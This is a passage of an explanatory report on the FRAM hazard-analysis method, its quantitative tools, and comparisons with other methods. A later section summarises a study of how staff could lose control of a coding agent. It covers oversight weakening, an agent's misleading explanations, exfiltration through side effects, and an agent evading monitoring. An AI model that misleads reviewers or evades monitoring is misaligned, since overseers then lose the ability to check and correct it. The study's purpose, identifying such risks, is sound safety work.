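4. The computer drew a timing and a precision score for each output, multiplied them by the two coupling factors and the scenario factor, and repeated this 1,000 times. A coupling counted as critical if its score exceeded 24 in more than 5% of the runs.

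The researchers compared six scenarios. The coupling between pilot–controller communication and an aircraft starting to cross never exceeded the threshold in the easiest scenario, but exceeded it in 77% of runs in the worst. They recommended monitoring whether controllers and pilots use standard phrases and full call signs.

Simulation spares the analyst much tedious arithmetic and applies the same rules to every coupling. But experts have to supply many more numbers than for a qualitative model. Rating the four conditions alone took 96 numbers for 24 functions, and would take 256 for 64 functions. The researchers kept their example small partly to limit computing time. Faster computers have since eased that problem, but people still have to provide the inputs.

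The results can also depend heavily on small changes in those inputs. The only change from the first scenario to the second was that the experts' score for the controllers' condition rose from 1 to 2, yet the crossing coupling went from never exceeding the threshold to exceeding it in 27.5% of runs. Raising the score from 2 to 4 made no further difference. A formula that multiplies a few whole numbers and compares the result with a fixed threshold will produce jumps like this whether or not controllers really have such a tipping point.

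In the hospital example, Meera and Jonas's disagreement would change the formula's result. Suppose a label is on time (1) but wrong (4), on an afternoon with the highest scenario factor (4), and the coupling has no effect on timing. Meera, who considers wrong labels misleading, enters a precision factor of 2 and gets 1 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 32. Jonas, who expects radiologists to compensate, enters 0.5 and gets 8. Only Meera's score is above the threshold of 24, although both have the same interviews and software.

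The 5% rule matters even more here because only 3% of the hospital's labels are wrong. If the others are precise and on time, the coupling can exceed the threshold in at most about 3% of runs, so the simulation would classify it as not critical even with Meera's numbers. The rule works for everyday communication problems, but it would discard the rare mistake that helped leave a bleed unread. A safety board could choose a stricter rule but would then have more couplings to investigate.

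The formula also scores each coupling separately, so a late output from one function doesn't change the probability that the next function will be late. Patriarca and colleagues look for resonance afterwards, by finding chains of at least three functions joined by critical couplings. This identifies where variability might combine, but it doesn't calculate the combined effect. They present the method as support for an investigation rather than a source of simple numerical answers, and suggest that real data could help validate it.

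### Passing values through the model

The Visualiser now lets analysts calculate how a change in one function affects the next. *How to Use the Metadata Facility in FRAM* (Hill and Slater, 2024) explains how to attach named values and equations to functions. In its example, a 1,000-watt kettle heats a litre of water from 20°C for five minutes. The model calculates a temperature of 91.7°C, passes it to the function that makes the tea and rates the tea as good. With two litres, the water reaches only 55.85°C and the tea is weak. The software can also repeat the calculation with random starting values and handle feedback loops.

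This is closer to what FRAM describes, because a change upstream alters the result downstream. But the results are only as good as the equations. With half a litre of water, the kettle equation gives 163°C, because it doesn't cap the temperature at boiling point. One suggested setting draws the starting temperature from a normal distribution with a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 10°C, so about one run in 44 would start below freezing. Hill and Slater deliberately set the physics aside to keep the demonstration simple, and the error is easy to spot in something as familiar as a kettle.

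Errors would be harder to spot in the hospital model. There is a known equation for heating water, but not for how a radiologist near the end of a shift responds to a wrong label. An analyst could estimate such a relationship from past records, and this would be worthwhile for a few important couplings. In a model with hundreds of couplings, most of the equations would probably be guesses.

### FRAMalyse

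*FRAMalyse* (Grabbe and Du, 2025) combines several of these remedies in one program. It imports a model from the Visualiser through Excel files, arranges the functions by agent and stage, and calculates how variable and how connected each one is. It can also run a Monte Carlo simulation and mark in red any chain of three functions whose couplings too often exceed a chosen threshold together. Other displays rank the functions or compare instantiations.

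The measures come from *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic* (Grabbe, Gales and colleagues, 2021). The paper compared a human driver with automation and recommended having the two work together rather than fully automating the driving. Counting connections by hand in a 285-function model is tedious, but the program could show in minutes which functions have the most. Its standard charts should also make results easier to explain to managers, who tend to want numbers, as Grabbe and Du observe.

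One criticism is that analysts build their own evaluations, which makes studies hard to compare. Studies that use FRAMalyse can have the same problem, because users can change all its numerical values, including the variability scores and amplification factors. Two hospitals could therefore produce identical-looking charts from different assumptions. Sharing default values and publishing the chosen values with every chart would help.

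The program analyses a model at a single point in time, so it doesn't follow feedback or changes in behaviour. When Grabbe and Du described it, only their colleagues had tested it, and tests with outside experts were still to come. They also warn that a quantitative tool could lead users back to reductionism, the habit of explaining a system by its separate parts, which FRAM was meant to avoid.

### The dispute over the FRAMifier

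A dispute arose in 2025 over how much formal calculation FRAM can accommodate. Pieter Bots and Arie Adriaensen had developed the FRAMifier, an open-source, browser-based modelling tool that enforces rules about how functions behave. Analysts arrange functions in a hierarchy and write logical expressions that determine when each one becomes active. The tool then advances the model in time steps.

Slater (2025), in *Review of "Semantical Challenges in FRAM While Developing the FRAMifier"*, praised the developers for addressing real problems, including the tangle of lines in large models, but argued that the FRAMifier departs from FRAM's purpose. Its fixed expressions could leave too little room for human judgement, and its time steps might encourage people to read a model as a sequence of events. He also objected to giving each function only one parent, because a function can serve different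 purposes in different situations. The ward doctor's telephone call, for example, belongs both to treating the patient and to managing the reading list.

The objection to a compulsory hierarchy is reasonable. But giving functions a parent to tidy a diagram is no more unusual than using the Visualiser's grouping feature, which also places detailed functions under one parent.

Slater's objection to formal logic is less convincing, because the Visualiser's simulation also advances in cycles and relies on similar choices. By default, a function that has received its input produces its output once all its other aspects are present, but the analyst can change this rule or add an equation. Slater prefers the Visualiser's approach because it keeps these calculations separate from the model's structure, so an analyst can change the interpretation without rebuilding the model. That is a practical advantage,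 but it doesn't make the analyst's equations more accurate.

In both tools, the rules and numbers depend on the analyst's judgement. An analyst using the FRAMifier has to decide whether "read the scan" can start before anyone has confirmed the patient's identity. Writing that decision as an expression still involves judgement, and it may hide the fact that radiologists only sometimes wait, but it lets a colleague find the assumption. In a purely qualitative analysis, the same assumption might exist only in the analyst's head.

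Simulation is most useful when analysts use this openness. Meera and Jonas could run the hospital model with each of their factors for a wrong label. If the same couplings ranked highest either way, their disagreement wouldn't matter much to the decision. If the ranking changed, they would know which question to take back to the radiologists. Running the model another 10,000 times with only Meera's numbers would make the percentages steadier, but it wouldn't make her numbers more likely to be right.

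### Is FRAM only slow because it is new?

Hollnagel replies to complaints about time and difficulty in *Strengths & Weaknesses*, an undated page on the method's official website. He describes both weaknesses as merely apparent, because any method takes effort the first time. The method may seem more difficult to a team used to a simple recipe such as root cause analysis, which looks for the underlying causes of a particular accident.

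This is partly right. A team new to FRAM has to learn the six aspects, the software and a new way of asking about work, and should need less time for that on its second project. The study by Damen and colleagues also supports the reply for small models. The investigators attended workshops and had experienced supervisors, and they judged their 47 hours comparable to the time a conventional root cause analysis takes.

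The reply is much weaker for large models. Hollnagel first described FRAM in 2004, so the method is no longer new. Patriarca had already published a way to simulate FRAM models before the neurosurgery study, so inexperience can't explain why that model overwhelmed its makers. Six years later, Patriarca and Simone (2024), in *Conceptualization of a functional random walker for the analysis of socio-technical systems*, still described FRAM as hard to use reliably on large models and proposed another computational aid that traces random routes through the network of functions. In 2025 Slater, one of the method's strongest supporters, wrote that practitioners still underuse it.

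Underuse alone doesn't prove that FRAM is too difficult, because managers may prefer a familiar method and regulators may ask for numbers that FRAM doesn't normally provide. But experience doesn't reduce the number of possible couplings, which is 20,160 for a model with 64 functions. An expert will dismiss irrelevant couplings faster than a beginner, but may also dismiss one that matters.

A fair test would record the hours one team spends on its first, third and fifth analyses of systems of similar size, and how many important couplings an independent reviewer finds missing in each. If the hours fell and the omissions did not increase, Hollnagel would be right about the effort of learning. The figures from the heart-surgery and neurosurgery studies can't show this, because they come from different teams working on different systems.

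## Whether other hazard analysis methods do better

A hospital that finds FRAM slow or inconsistent would benefit from switching to another method only if that method didn't have the same faults. Researchers have tested several alternatives more thoroughly than FRAM. Their results suggest that disagreement between analysts and thin evidence of validity are common among methods that rely on judgement. FRAM's lack of a clear stopping point is less common, although reaching the stopping point in other methods is weaker evidence that the analysis is complete than it appears to be.

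### Tests of six other methods

*Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* (Salmon, Read and colleagues, 2020) lists the lack of reliability and validity evidence as a long-standing problem of methods that treat work as a system. Some of the same researchers have since supplied part of that evidence.

In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (2021), Hulme, Stanton, Walker and colleagues trained safety practitioners in three methods for explaining accidents. In AcciMap, the analyst places contributing factors on levels that run from equipment up to government and links them. In STAMP-CAST, the analyst looks for failures of control and feedback. In AcciNet, the analyst attaches contributing factors to a network of tasks. The practitioners' analyses matched an expert analysis only weakly to moderately, and the researchers judged the validity of all three methods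 unsatisfactory.

The group then tested whether analysts agreed with one another and whether each analyst's results stayed consistent over time. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 people with safety-related jobs applied all three methods to the death of a pedestrian hit by an automated Uber car in Arizona in 2018. They had an hour for each method and repeated the exercise four weeks later. The researchers compared each person's first and second analyses, then compared the second analyses of ten experienced participants with one another.

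The hit rate below is the share of one analysis's choices that also appeared in the other. The Matthews coefficient, applied earlier to the driving-simulator results, is 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Comparison | AcciMap | STAMP-CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same analyst, hit rate (mean) | 56% | 54% | 55% |
| Same analyst, Matthews coefficient (mean) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Different analysts, hit rate (median) | 42% | 57% | 42% |
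| Different analysts, Matthews coefficient (median) | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

The researchers wanted a hit rate above 80%, and no method came close. Participants had the most trouble with the links in AcciMap, where the average hit rate was 36% when the same person repeated the analysis and about 27% between two people. In an earlier healthcare study that the researchers describe, three teams using AcciMap found 15, 31 and 21 links. FRAM may have the same problem, because its analysts also have to decide what is connected to what. But an AcciMap link can be almost any causal relation, whereas FRAM's six aspects might make its couplings more consistent.

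Analysts agreed with one another most when using STAMP-CAST. The researchers suggest this was because its diagram of who controlled whom suited the case and its list of failure types was simple. Participants also had only 17 factors to place, compared with 37 in AcciMap and 35 in AcciNet, so the tasks weren't equally hard.

All these scores probably overstate how well the methods perform. The researchers supplied the contributing factors, the control diagram and the task network, and they expected less agreement if participants had built the diagram and the network themselves. But most participants were new to the methods, and experts might have done better.

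In 2021 the group also published a test of three methods for predicting risks. Analysts using STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) search for unsafe control actions. In EAST-BL, they consider what would happen if the links between tasks, people and information broke. In Net-HARMS, they look for risks within tasks and for risks that emerge when tasks affect one another. Participants applied the methods on two occasions. They identified the most risks with STPA, but all three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

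Combining several people's analyses may help. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* found that individuals using Net-HARMS did poorly against an expert analysis, but that their pooled results were significantly better. However, the 2023 test includes a warning that pooling unreliable analyses also collects false alarms. Suppose a hospital has ten real dangers, and Meera and Jonas each independently find half of them and also list five false ones. Their combined list would include seven or eight of the real dangers and up to ten false ones. A safety board might accept the false alarms if each takes an hour to check, but not if each means redesigning a ward.

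### Giving FRAM the same test

Grabbe and colleagues thought repeat tests were unsuitable for FRAM, but researchers have run them on these six methods, which also rely on judgement. The 2023 design would transfer easily to part of a FRAM analysis. Thirty analysts could receive the hospital's five functions and the same interview transcripts, then choose the couplings, rate the variability and name the dangerous combinations.

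That test would skip the choice of boundary and the choice of functions, where Meera and Jonas first disagreed. To include these, analysts would have to start from the transcripts alone. They would need fewer than the 47 hours that Damen and colleagues needed at each hospital, but even at 30 hours each, 30 analysts would need 900 hours to do the exercise once.

The researchers would also need a suitable measure of agreement. In a model with 23 functions, any two analysts will agree that most of the 2,530 possible couplings don't exist. Suppose each analyst draws 40 couplings and they have 20 in common. They agree on 98% of the possible couplings, even though each found only half of the couplings the other drew. The Matthews coefficient is 0.49, the same as for different analysts using STAMP-CAST.

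### SHERPA and FRAM on one ward

*What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?* (Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues, 2024) compares FRAM with SHERPA, a 1980s method in which the analyst breaks a task into steps and considers how a person could get each one wrong. One researcher used both methods to study how a 54-bed surgical emergency unit in England responds when patients deteriorate after an operation.

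For SHERPA, the researcher consulted four clinicians. The analysis covered 28 steps and listed 31 possible failures, such as a nurse misreading vital signs or a junior doctor failing to recognise internal bleeding. The recommendations included adequate staffing, less reliance on agency nurses, more training and up-to-date procedures.

The FRAM analysis drew on 31 interviews and workshops. It explained why nurses don't always check vital signs at the prescribed time. A nurse may let a patient sleep, or go first to someone who seems sicker. Doctors who are worried about a patient may ask for more frequent checks and a lower threshold for raising the alarm. The suggestions included shared workspaces where staff could exchange concerns, and treatment plans that anticipate complications from the day of admission.

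Managers could trace each SHERPA recommendation to a particular failure, but most were familiar. The FRAM suggestions addressed wider problems, but their link to a particular risk was less obvious, and a project team might not have the authority to carry out some of them.

Sujan and colleagues don't claim that either method is superior, and their comparison couldn't have shown it. The FRAM analysis had far more informants, so some of its richer detail may have come from the extra interviews. One person did both analyses, so knowledge could have carried over from one to the other. The researcher also used FRAM without its ratings of timing and precision.

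SHERPA shows that a method based on judgement can be reliable. Sujan and colleagues report that several earlier studies found its reliability and validity to be good. But SHERPA analysts answer a narrower question, usually how one person could get one step wrong, and they can agree on that more easily than on how a sleeping patient, a busy nurse and a worried doctor affect one another.

### What practitioners find difficult

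Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021), in *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods*, interviewed 11 safety experts and held two focus groups with 18 others. The practitioners and industry specialists among the 29 had worked in rail, aviation, oil and gas or nuclear power for an average of 18 years. One focus group had five practitioners with little or no experience of FRAM, and the other had 13 people who knew it. The groups discussed how railway staff close a line so that maintenance workers can go onto the track. They looked for human errors, then for ways variations in separate steps could combine.

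Ten of the 13 participants who knew FRAM found complex combinations, but only two of the five newcomers did. The other three considered only how each step depended on the one before. One practitioner called resonance "a metaphor that doesn't really speak to me". Some participants also didn't know how far to take the analysis, although they were working from a list of steps. The unfamiliar vocabulary is a problem specific to FRAM, and better examples and training would probably reduce it.

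Eight of the 29 called FRAM time-consuming and complex. Five of them already knew the method, so Hollnagel's reply that any method takes effort the first time doesn't fully answer their complaint. Eight people also thought FRAM led to more detailed recommendations.

The participants had similar complaints about other methods. Three said that the results of established risk workshops depended on who was in the room, and two said the workshops could take a long time. Users found STAMP, the theory behind STAMP-CAST and STPA, thorough but hard to apply. Two people said an analyst could get any number they wanted from tools that calculate the probability of human error. Farooqi and colleagues collected opinions rather than timings, so their study can't show whether FRAM takes longer than STPA for the same job.

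### Where other analyses end

To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts from an unwanted event, such as a bleed left unread until morning, and works down through its possible causes. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* describes this as following each pathway of failure until reaching an endpoint. These endpoints are called basic events, and one could be "the software gives the wrong label", with a probability of 3%.

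But the wrong label is a basic event only because the analyst stopped there. Somebody could still ask why the software misses small bleeds. A measured failure rate is a better reason to stop than the assumption that a background function is stable, but it doesn't explain what causes the failures.

STPA has a clearer stopping point for an intermediate stage of the analysis. In the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the work, lists the control actions and considers four ways each could be unsafe: not taking it, taking it when it is dangerous, taking it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Four control actions therefore make 16 questions, and a fifth adds only four more.

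The analyst then has to describe the scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action, and the number of scenarios has no natural limit. The software might label a bleed as routine because the bleed is small, because the scanner is new or because of a recent update. The choice of control actions is also open. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* applied STPA and acknowledged that a user's possible actions could be numerous, so it used a task scenario to pick the essential ones.

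| Method | Where the analysis ends | How it grows | What the analyst still has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Basic events | With every cause the analyst breaks down further | Which causes to break down |
| STPA | Unsafe control actions, then scenarios | Four questions per control action, then any number of scenarios | The control diagram and the scenarios |
| SHERPA | Possible errors at each step | Up to 24 error types per step | How finely to divide the task, and which errors are credible |
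| FRAM | Background functions | Ten states per output, multiplied across functions | Which functions are stable, and which combinations to follow |

SHERPA relies on judgement even though it provides a list of errors. On the surgical unit, 28 steps and 24 error types made 672 possible pairs of step and error, but the final table had only 31 failures. The researcher asked clinicians how each step might fail and raised only some of the listed errors. The researcher and the clinicians also divided a step further only when they thought the detail would be useful, much as a FRAM analyst does.

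HAZOP analyses can also grow large, as FRAM analyses do. In HAZOP, analysts apply guide words such as "late" or "more" to each part of a process. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* criticises a version of HAZOP based on software diagrams for generating many deviations, relying heavily on expert judgement and carrying any gaps in the diagrams into its results.

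FRAM's own scales would support a finite check like STPA's. The hospital model has five outputs with ten possible states each, so checking each state once would take 50 questions. The numbers become unmanageable only when the analyst combines the states, and an analyst using STPA postpones that problem by taking one control action at a time. So FRAM's trouble with scale comes largely from its aim of examining combinations. FRAM also has no required list of questions, but its users could write one.

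### Completeness or only agreement

Answering every question in an STPA table makes an analysis thorough only for the actions in the diagram. If Jonas left the sorting software out of his diagram, none of the questions would be about a wrong label, even if his colleagues agreed closely on the answers.

The list can still expose some omissions. If Jonas had included the ward doctor's telephone call as a control action, he would have had to consider what happens when the doctor doesn't call. In his FRAM analysis, he could assume that the doctor would. A reviewer can also spot a blank cell in a table more easily than a question that nobody thought to ask.

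Agreement on a number can be just as misleading. Suppose 10% of scans arrive late, 3% of labels are wrong and the radiologist's list is long 20% of the time. Two analysts who draw a fault tree and treat these as independent will both calculate that all three coincide for 0.06% of scans. But if one backlog causes both the late scans and the long lists, every late scan may arrive when the list is long, which raises the figure to 0.3%, five times higher. A good fault-tree analyst who noticed the shared cause would add it, and FRAM encourages analysts to look for such connections, but neither method guarantees that they will find this one.

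### What a fair comparison would need

*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) came closer than most studies to a direct comparison. Four analysts assessed the same hypothetical workplace, each using a different method (STPA, EAST-BL, Net-HARMS or FRAM), and the researchers scored the results against a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate, the highest Matthews coefficient and the second-lowest false alarm rate. But each method had only one analyst, so the differences could have come from the analysts rather than the methods. In the 2023 accident test, participants using the same method varied considerably.

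A fair comparison would randomly assign several analysts to each method and give them all the same training, documents, interview transcripts and hours. Fixing the materials and hours would prevent one method from looking better only because its users had interviewed more people. A separate trial could let analysts work until they considered the job finished and record the time, which would show how much time FRAM's lack of a clear stopping rule adds.

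Judges who didn't know which method each analyst had used would then compare the predicted dangers and recommendations, rewritten in plain language without hexagons or control diagrams. For the radiology department, researchers could withhold a year of incident reports and waiting times from the analysts, then count how many predicted delays appeared in those records and how many recorded delays each analyst missed. They would have to investigate unmatched predictions before calling them false alarms. They shouldn't use an expert analysis made with one of the competing methods as the standard.

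## AI components whose workings cannot be inspected

The sorting software in the invented hospital learned to recognise urgent scans from a large number of labelled examples. Nobody wrote it a rule for spotting a bleed, so there is none to look up, and even its developers may be unable to say why it marked one scan as urgent and another as routine. Engineers call a component opaque when people can see its inputs and outputs but can't follow the steps between them well enough to explain or predict the result.

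### What FRAM needs to know about a component

Opacity hardly affects the first step of FRAM, describing the functions. Hollnagel describes a function by what has to be done and leaves open how it is done. "Sort the scans by urgency" would have the same output whether an AI component did it or a receptionist did it from the doctors' requests. Analysts already treat people this way, since they can draw "read the scan" without knowing how the radiologist's brain works.

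Hill and Slater (2024), in *Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, see this as a strength. They describe functions as independent of whoever or whatever performs them, and say that "black box" AI makes the need for better modelling methods more urgent. They are right that an opaque component fits into the diagram as easily as any other, but it is difficult for the analyst to describe how its output varies, as step two requires.

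Hollnagel names only two internal causes of variability in technology, physical wear and poorly understood inner workings. The second confuses opacity with variability. If the sorting software always gives the same label to the same image, its output is regular even if nobody understands how it works, whereas the result of a coin toss varies even though its mechanism is well understood. Opacity mostly limits what an analyst knows about variability, and is a poor guide to how much there is.

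Some AI systems give different answers to identical inputs. One reason is that large language models often choose each word partly at random. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, also trace the variation to the limited precision with which computers store numbers, because small rounding errors can grow as the calculation proceeds. An error that might change a payroll total by a fraction of a penny can change a word in a language model's output, and every later word depends on that one.

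### Choosing a default

An analyst without measurements falls back on FRAM's default assumption that technology is stable. Hollnagel allows exceptions, and Grabbe and colleagues made one when they compared a human driver with automation. But the handbook offers no other default, so an analyst who rejects this one for the sorting software must choose another assumption.

FRAM's default for people, frequent and wide variation, may not fit AI components either. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) compared 34 language models with 106 people on a task that required producing words beginning with a given letter. The models' answers were consistently less diverse than the people's, and often even less so with newer models and "thinking" modes.

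Listing words is a very different task from reading scans, and low diversity doesn't mean few mistakes, because a system can give the same wrong answer every time. Ten radiologists who each miss a few bleeds will probably miss different ones, so a second reader helps. If the software fails on a particular kind of bleed, it may miss nearly every bleed of that kind, and running it again would not help.

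No single default could cover all AI systems. Ye (2026), in *Stop drawing scientific claims from LLM social simulations without robustness audits*, had language models play a repeated game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. A minor change in how the instructions were presented shifted one model's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points and another's by 1 point. An analyst who had studied only the second model would have good evidence that it was stable, but could not infer from this that the first was too.

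### A coding agent inside an AI company

The most detailed attempt to apply FRAM to a modern AI system concerns a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software with some independence. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled the agent's use inside a generic company that develops advanced AI, to find out how staff could lose the ability to limit, check, reverse or stop its changes in time to prevent serious harm. They also applied STPA and a related method, STECA, which is used to find gaps in how an organisation describes its controls.

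Their FRAM model has six functions, the first four in the foreground and the last two in the background:

| Function | Who or what performs it | How the output can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software using an AI agent | A developer | Exact or vague instructions; careful or automatic approval of the agent's actions |
| Generate and execute code changes | The AI agent | Sound code or subtle security defects; accurate or misleading explanations |
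| Integrate changes into the codebase | Automated checks, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer | Close or cursory review |
| Monitor and oversee agent activity | Monitoring software and human analysts | Missed problems, false alarms, and risk scores that come too late |
| Provide infrastructure and computing power | Platform engineers | Assumed stable |
| Set and maintain policies and permissions | Safety, security and management staff | Assumed stable during a single coding task |

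Three features of the model guided the analysis. The decision to accept new code depends on the developer, the agent, the monitoring and the company's policies. The policies regulate all four foreground functions, so a change in them affects all four at once. The monitoring takes place after a session ends, so the code may already be in use when the risk score arrives.

Carlucci and colleagues then asked what would happen if several functions were merely "acceptable" at the same time, FRAM's middle rating for precision. They arrived at four patterns:

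1. The controls loosen together. Staff add exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each adjustment is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressures and weaken control in the same direction.
2. The company switches to a new model while its monitoring is still calibrated to the old one.
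3. The agent's own work fills the codebase. Because the agent reads existing code before starting the next task, any systematic bias it has can become part of the tests that should detect that bias.
4. The human reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, and tends to confirm what the agent says it intended instead of judging the code afresh. This can happen to a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

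They also discarded two patterns. In the first, the agent smuggled information out through side effects of its work, which they judged unrealistic given the controls they had assumed. The second, a gradual decay of the control software, turned out to be a matter for ordinary software quality management. These rejections, which analysts seldom publish, show that the method did not turn every suspicion into a finding.

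The fourth pattern is the easiest to test. A company could plant defects in a set of code changes, give reviewers half of the changes with the agent's explanation and half without, and compare how many defects they catch.

FRAM assumes that no component deliberately works against its controls, so it would not cover an agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring.

### What the documents could not supply

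Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, such as companies' safety frameworks and risk reports, and did not observe anyone at work. They found this less of a problem than they had feared, since the documents were enough to produce plausible patterns. But they acknowledge that they modelled work-as-imagined, and that only the companies have the records needed to tell whether the controls are really loosening or how strongly explanations sway reviewers. They suggest that companies disclose figures such as the number and age of permission exceptions, the delay between an alert and a response, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer.

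The model shows two of FRAM's familiar weaknesses. One is where the boundary is drawn. "Set and maintain policies and permissions" is a background function, but the first pattern depends on the policies changing, so the researchers moved it into the foreground for that pattern alone. They gave it only outputs, so the pressures that make staff relax the rules appear in the text but don't come from any function in the model. The other weakness is that they left out reviewers' time, treating it as a resource that is always available, although in the first pattern a growing amount of code competes for a fixed amount of reviewers' attention. The study was a deliberately simple demonstration, and a fuller model could fix both weaknesses.

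The other weakness is that the results depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues write that different analysts would plausibly draw different models and find different hazards from the same sources. They offer their own analysis as one defensible application, and regard this variation as normal for such methods, which make judgements open to inspection without removing them. The admission is useful, but readers can't learn from it how different another model would be. For example, they combine automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer in one function. An analyst who gave the AI reviewer its own function would have to ask whether it overlooks the same defects as the agent, a concern they raise only in their detailed notes. They also used a language model to suggest couplings and patterns, and warn that this may have skewed what they considered.

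The study's researchers had to override FRAM's assumption that technology varies little. In their view, the AI agent varies as often and as widely as a person, but at machine speed and without a person's sense of the situation or accountability to colleagues. They suggest formally extending FRAM to cover functions that are neither human nor technological in the traditional sense. A new category would at least stop analysts from classifying an AI agent as stable by habit. It would not show how often this agent writes insecure code, which the study does not measure.

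*Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* describes a FRAM model of how hospital staff treat wounds after surgery, made to help design robots that could assist them. The researchers built the model's functions from 28 observations and checked them against published descriptions. Such observations are much better evidence of work-as-done than company documents. They show the variation a robot would have to cope with, but an analyst would need other data to describe how the robot itself varies.

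Developers of AI tend to have the reverse problem. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects on AI, robots and autonomous machines and found that only one had used a method to study the wider work system. That project's researchers observed and interviewed ambulance staff before recommending how the service should use an AI tool.

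### Where to stop inside an opaque component

Opacity seems to settle one of the questions about when to stop dividing functions. An analyst can split "read the scan" into three smaller functions by asking a radiologist what steps she takes. But nobody can describe the sorting software's steps in terms meaningful to hospital staff, so its function stays whole, and the two analysts, Meera and Jonas, have one fewer choice to disagree about.

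Being unable to inspect a component is a weak reason to stop the analysis there. A background function is supposed to mark the point where variability no longer matters, and a component that cannot be inspected may be the most variable part of the model. Such a component should stay in the foreground, even if its analysis consists of a single measured error rate.

The component may also be easier to inspect than it looks. A coding agent leaves a record of the commands it ran and the files it changed, so an analyst could divide its work into "choose a plan", "edit the code" and "run the tests". The record would show what the agent did at each stage, but not why.

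An analyst who extends the model outwards from the software soon reaches the supplier. The software's labels depend on which scans the supplier used for training and who labelled those scans, and a hospital may be unable to find out either. "Train the sorting software" could go into the model as a background function, since training is finished before the afternoon begins. But its output would be stable only in the sense that it stays the same during the afternoon, and like a poor reading protocol, it could still be flawed.

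### When experts agree about software they can't explain

Opacity most weakens the usual check on a FRAM model, which is to show it to people who know the work. The radiologists can say with authority that they read down the list in order, but they have much less evidence about when the software gets a label wrong.

If eight radiologists share the reading, each comes across only about four of the roughly 31 bleeds that the software mislabels in a year. Four cases are too few to reveal that the software does worse on small bleeds near the base of the skull, or on patients who moved during the scan. All eight might still agree that it misses "the small ones", because they heard it from each other or from the supplier's trainer. An analyst who recorded this as unanimous expert support would be treating hearsay as eight independent observations.

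Even extensive experience with an AI component can mislead people. Preston and colleagues cite research in which AI classified skin lesions more accurately than clinicians when the images resembled its training data, but did significantly worse on images from elsewhere. Clinicians who had watched it handle familiar images would have had good reason to trust it, but would have been wrong to trust it on the new ones.

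Human colleagues are opaque too, and people often give poor accounts of why they made a decision. But the radiologist can say that she was hurrying because her shift ended at five, and others who have worked that shift can judge whether this is likely. They know from experience how tiredness affects reading, but they have no comparable experience to help them judge why the sorting software produced a particular result.

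Asking the AI system for its reasons helps less than it may seem to, because a language model's explanation, however fluent, is another output that may be wrong. Carlucci and colleagues note that a coding agent may describe a security check as redundant because it has misjudged the check, without intending to deceive. Reviewers who then agree with the explanation are partly repeating what the agent told them.

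Expert review is still useful for everything around the component. Staff can tell the analyst which images reach the software, what the night reader does with a label, and whether a ward doctor would know when to phone. Their accounts are evidence of content validity, which the model needs. But the rating of the software's own output should not be decided by a vote among experts.

### Running the software 400 times

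The hospital doesn't have to rely on opinion about the labels, because it can run the software on old scans. At 20 bleeds a week, 400 scans that showed a bleed would take about five months of records to collect. Suppose the software marks 20 of them as routine, an error rate of 5%. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion p measured in n independent trials is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

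which here gives 0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400), or 5% give or take about 2 points. The true rate for scans like these is probably between 3% and 7%. With 100 scans the margin would be about 4 points, and halving the 2-point margin to 1 would take about 1,600 scans. If the software made no errors at all in 400 scans, the hospital could still rule out only rates above roughly 0.75%.

*Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) recommends testing a radiology AI tool offline on the hospital's own data before anyone uses it, then running a limited trial and monitoring the tool afterwards. A FRAM analyst could use the error rate from the offline test without extra work.

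If the program always gives the same label to the same scan, the 400 runs need to use 400 different scans. Running it ten times on each of 40 scans would give the hospital only 40 independent results and a margin of about 7 points. A language model that sorted written requests might give different answers to the same request, so its test would need many different requests and several runs of each, to separate variation between requests from variation between runs.

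The result also applies only to the version tested, since an update can change it, and to the mix of inputs used in the test. Suppose 300 of the scans came from an old scanner and produced 6 errors, while 100 came from a new one and produced 14. The overall error rate is 5%, but the rate is 2% on the old scanner and 14% on the new one. If the hospital scraps the old scanner, the overall rate should rise to about 14% even though the software has not changed. Hollnagel lists conditions outside the design specification as a cause of variability in technology, but a system that learned from examples may have no specification detailed enough to determine whether the new scanner's images fall outside it.

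Testing would narrow the disagreement between Meera and Jonas but not end it. Both would have to accept the same error rate, but they could still rate the output differently, because they disagree about how well radiologists compensate for a wrong label. In its review of safety methods, *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* similarly says that checks on the AI function help to make that function trustworthy but do not fully address how clinicians and the AI work together.

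Newer FRAM software could at least use the measured error rate. Slater and Hill (2025), in *An “Intelligent” FMV*, describe the Visualiser as a way to estimate outcome probabilities, so an analyst could presumably enter 5% for a wrong label instead of an expert's guess. The calculation would also need the probability that a radiologist catches the mistake on a busy afternoon, which the hospital can't measure by running the AI again.

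### Compared with ordinary software and with people

Whether an AI component makes FRAM's problems worse depends on what it replaces. Without it, the hospital might sort its scans with a simple program that puts emergency requests first, or have a radiographer sort them.

| | Simple program | AI sorting software | Radiographer |
|---|---|---|---|
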